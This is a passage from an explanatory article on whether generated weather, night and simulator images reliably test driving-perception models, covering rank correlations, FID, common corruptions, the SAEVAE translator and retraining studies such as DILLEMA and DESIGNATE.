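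Small differences in the table are not reliable. With 40 models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.92, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are versions of the same design. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result, but a tester also needs enough models. With only five, the interval for the same correlation would be −0.13 to 0.99.

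A high correlation supports the ranking of models but not their failure rates. If three models score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 on real snow and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 on generated snow, the correlation is 1, although every generated score is 0.20 too low. Wrong labels can go unnoticed for the same reason. If the generator leaves out a pedestrian who is in the mask, the scores of all 40 models drop by about the same amount and their order hardly changes.

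The agreement is also weaker for individual classes. In the four kinds of bad weather, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.78 for cars, 0.52 to 0.72 for people, and 0.27 to 0.55 for riders. A correlation of 0.52 means the scores on generated images account for only about 27% of the variation in scores on real images. The correlation for bicycles in India was slightly negative, which Loiseau and colleagues link to how rarely bicycles appear in those photographs. A tester who wants to know which model finds pedestrians best in rain therefore has much weaker evidence than the overall correlation of 0.86 suggests.

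The study's results are another reason not to judge generators by FID, where lower values mean a closer match. Compared with real night photographs, TSIT's night images had an FID of 254 and unaltered daytime photographs had 237. The daytime photographs therefore scored as closer to real night photographs, even though TSIT's images predicted the models' performance at night far better. Loiseau and colleagues say that differences in street layout between the datasets raise the FID.

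### Whether coded filters predict real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines common corruptions, a standard set of coded changes that includes noise, blur, fog and snow. It finds a very strong correlation between models' average scores over all these changes and their scores on ACDC. A score based on the worst case predicts the ACDC scores even better.

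Results for single filters are less encouraging. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a strong correlation with ACDC for the snow filter, but only weak ones for the brightness and fog filters. It still concludes that the results favour using artificial changes over photographing real ones. That conclusion is reasonable for choosing the more robust of two models, but a tester who wants to know about fog in particular can't rely on the fog filter. (The comparison seems to use ACDC as a whole, which may partly explain the weak correlations.)

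Loiseau and colleagues compared filtered fog with real fog directly. Scores on the filtered images had a correlation of 0.70 with scores on real fog, compared with 0.78 for unaltered photographs, so the filter made the images a worse guide to performance in fog. The physics-based simulator did better, at 0.82, but it takes expert knowledge to build and works for only one kind of weather.

### Making simulator images look more like training images

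Simulators cause a similar problem. A model trained on photographs may fail in a simulator because the road is difficult or because the image looks rendered. In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, Amini and Nejati (2024) tried to remove the second cause by translating simulator images before giving them to the model.

They compared CycleGAN, neural style transfer (which gives one image the textures of another) and their own translator, SAEVAE. To build SAEVAE, they first trained a variational autoencoder V on the target images and froze it. They then trained a second autoencoder, S, on simulator images x with the loss

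$$L = \lVert S(x) - x\rVert_1 + \alpha\,\lVert V(S(x)) - S(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term keeps the translated image close to the original. The second term is small when V can rebuild the translated image, which suggests that the image resembles the target images. The weight α balances the two terms. After training, the tester needs only S.

For steering, the target images came from the Jungle track in Udacity's simulator. Amini and Nejati treat these images as real because they resemble real ones and researchers commonly train steering models on them. The test images came from another simulator, BeamNG, so the experiment measures the gap between two simulators.

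The four steering models had a mean absolute error of 0.245 on Udacity images and 0.522 on BeamNG images. Translation with SAEVAE lowered the BeamNG error to 0.364, which closes 57% of the gap. CycleGAN lowered it to 0.469, and style transfer made no difference. Some of the gap may exist because the correct angles came from a human driver in Udacity and from a program in BeamNG, a difference that image translation can't remove.

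The same models also drove on 100 random roads in BeamNG, where they left the lane 24% to 40% less often with SAEVAE than without a translator. (The paper's claim of up to 80% fewer and milder failures seems to refer to how far one model stayed from the edge of its lane.) The roads and the simulated car were the same in both cases, so the look of the images must have helped cause the failures that disappeared.

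Some of those failures may still be relevant, because a translator can also hide a weakness, for example by sharpening a lane marking that would be just as faint in a real camera image. Amini and Nejati checked whether translation made the tests less difficult, using several indirect measures such as neuron coverage and the share of images unlike the training set. Most of these changed little, but with CycleGAN the share of unusual images fell by 96% for one steering model. Some fall is expected, since the translator is meant to make images less unusual.

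Only the object detector test used real photographs, which came from the KITTI driving dataset. The detector was so inaccurate that the result is weak evidence. Its mean average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014 on the real photographs and 0.007 on simulated copies of the same kind of scene. SAEVAE raised the score on the simulated copies slightly, and CycleGAN lowered it to 0.004.

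### What retraining can show

Many studies train the model further on the generated images and present the improvement as evidence that the failures also occur on real images. Whether the improvement supports that conclusion depends on which images are used to measure it. Suppose a generator gives every snowy street the same grainy texture, and this texture confuses the model. Further training can teach the model to ignore the texture. Its score on new images from the same generator will rise, even if it handles real snow no better.

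DILLEMA's driving results don't rule out this possibility. Baresi and colleagues retrained a segmentation model with DILLEMA's images and measured how much its predicted masks overlapped the correct ones on average.

| Test images | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.32% | 88.76% | 3.44 points |
| Generated by DILLEMA | 72.45% | 80.32% | 7.87 points |

If the general improvement was the same on both sets, 3.44 of the 7.87 points gained on generated images are unrelated to the new weather or the generator. The other 4.43 points could mean that the model performs better in snow and dusk, or that it has adapted to DILLEMA's style. The gain on original images can't show which, because SHIFT's images are also computer-rendered. The evaluation also didn't include a model retrained on the original images alone, so even the 3.44 points may be due to longer training.

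Accuracy on pedestrians in the generated images rose from 38% to 62%. Some of this rise may be harmful, because where DILLEMA has erased a pedestrian, the mask still contains one, and training on such images teaches the model to predict pedestrians who aren't there.

DILLEMA's other retraining experiment used real photographs from ImageNet. Baresi and colleagues report that retraining improved ResNet18's accuracy by 52.27% on generated images and by 20.19% on the originals. Before retraining, accuracy was 46.7% on generated images and, according to the thesis behind DILLEMA, 79.0% on the originals. If the improvements are in percentage points, both accuracies rose to about 99%, which would be extraordinary on new images but not on images used in training. Baresi and colleagues say the retraining set combined the original data with the generated test cases, so the network may well have been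 tested on images it had been trained on.

DESIGNATE provides better evidence because Attaoui and colleagues tested the retrained models on 500 real Cityscapes photographs and included several controls. They added up to 900 images from each method to the 2,975 original training photographs, trained for 100 epochs and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the overlap for cars. In each row, a quarter of the photographs score at or below the last figure.

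| Images used for further training | Median | Average | Lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model as it was) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Original photographs only | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| With TACTIC's weather images | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| With GAN images of random positions | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| With DESIGNATE's images, without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| With DESIGNATE's images | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

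DESIGNATE raised the median on real images by 8 points, but 2 of those came from training for longer on the original photographs, which leaves a benefit of 6. GAN images of random positions added only one point beyond the longer training, so most of the benefit came from searching for scenes on which the model does badly. This suggests that many of those scenes exposed weaknesses that also matter on photographs. But the photographs show ordinary streets, so the result is not evidence about bad weather.

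In Attaoui and colleagues' own table, raw simulator images, made without the GAN, raised the median to 0.86, slightly more than the GAN images of random positions did. This contradicts their argument that unrealistic images would have brought little or no gain, and that the improvement therefore shows their images are realistic. TACTIC's images did no visible harm either, although in two of its five kinds of weather nobody could see the cars that the masks contained.

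Loiseau and colleagues found that the realism of generated images matters more for testing than for training. They selected 656 of the most realistic images from 23,040 photographs with painted-in objects. Rankings of models by how well they detect unknown objects matched the rankings on real photographs more closely when computed on the selected images than on the full set. For training a detector of unknown objects, the two sets worked about equally well. The detector's score on real photographs, out of 100, rose from 95.6 to 97.2 with the selected images and to 97.3 with the full set. Training on images with objects simply cut from other photographs and pasted in raised it to 97.8.

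A lack of improvement can be more informative. In DESIGNATE's Mars experiment, the crude simulator images produced without the GAN were the hardest for the model. But training on them lowered the average score on real Mars photographs from 0.49 to 0.47, whereas training on DESIGNATE's GAN images raised it to 0.53. This fits the suspicion that the model had failed on the simulator images mainly because of how they looked. Training on the GAN images also lowered the score that marks the best quarter of photographs from 0.77 to 0.69, so the model got worse on some of the images it had handled well.

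If generated images improve a model in one kind of weather, that doesn't prove the generator drew that weather well. Loiseau and colleagues used generated images to correct models' confidence, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. With images for 28 places, seasons and kinds of weather, the correction helped all 40 models on real photographs of rain. It still helped all 40 when the team left out the generated rain images.

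A tester can check whether the generated snow itself is useful by retraining two copies of the model on the same seed images, one with snowy versions and one with clear versions from the same generator. Both copies get the same amount of training and see the same traces of the generator. If the copy trained on snow does better on real snowy photographs, the snow was useful.
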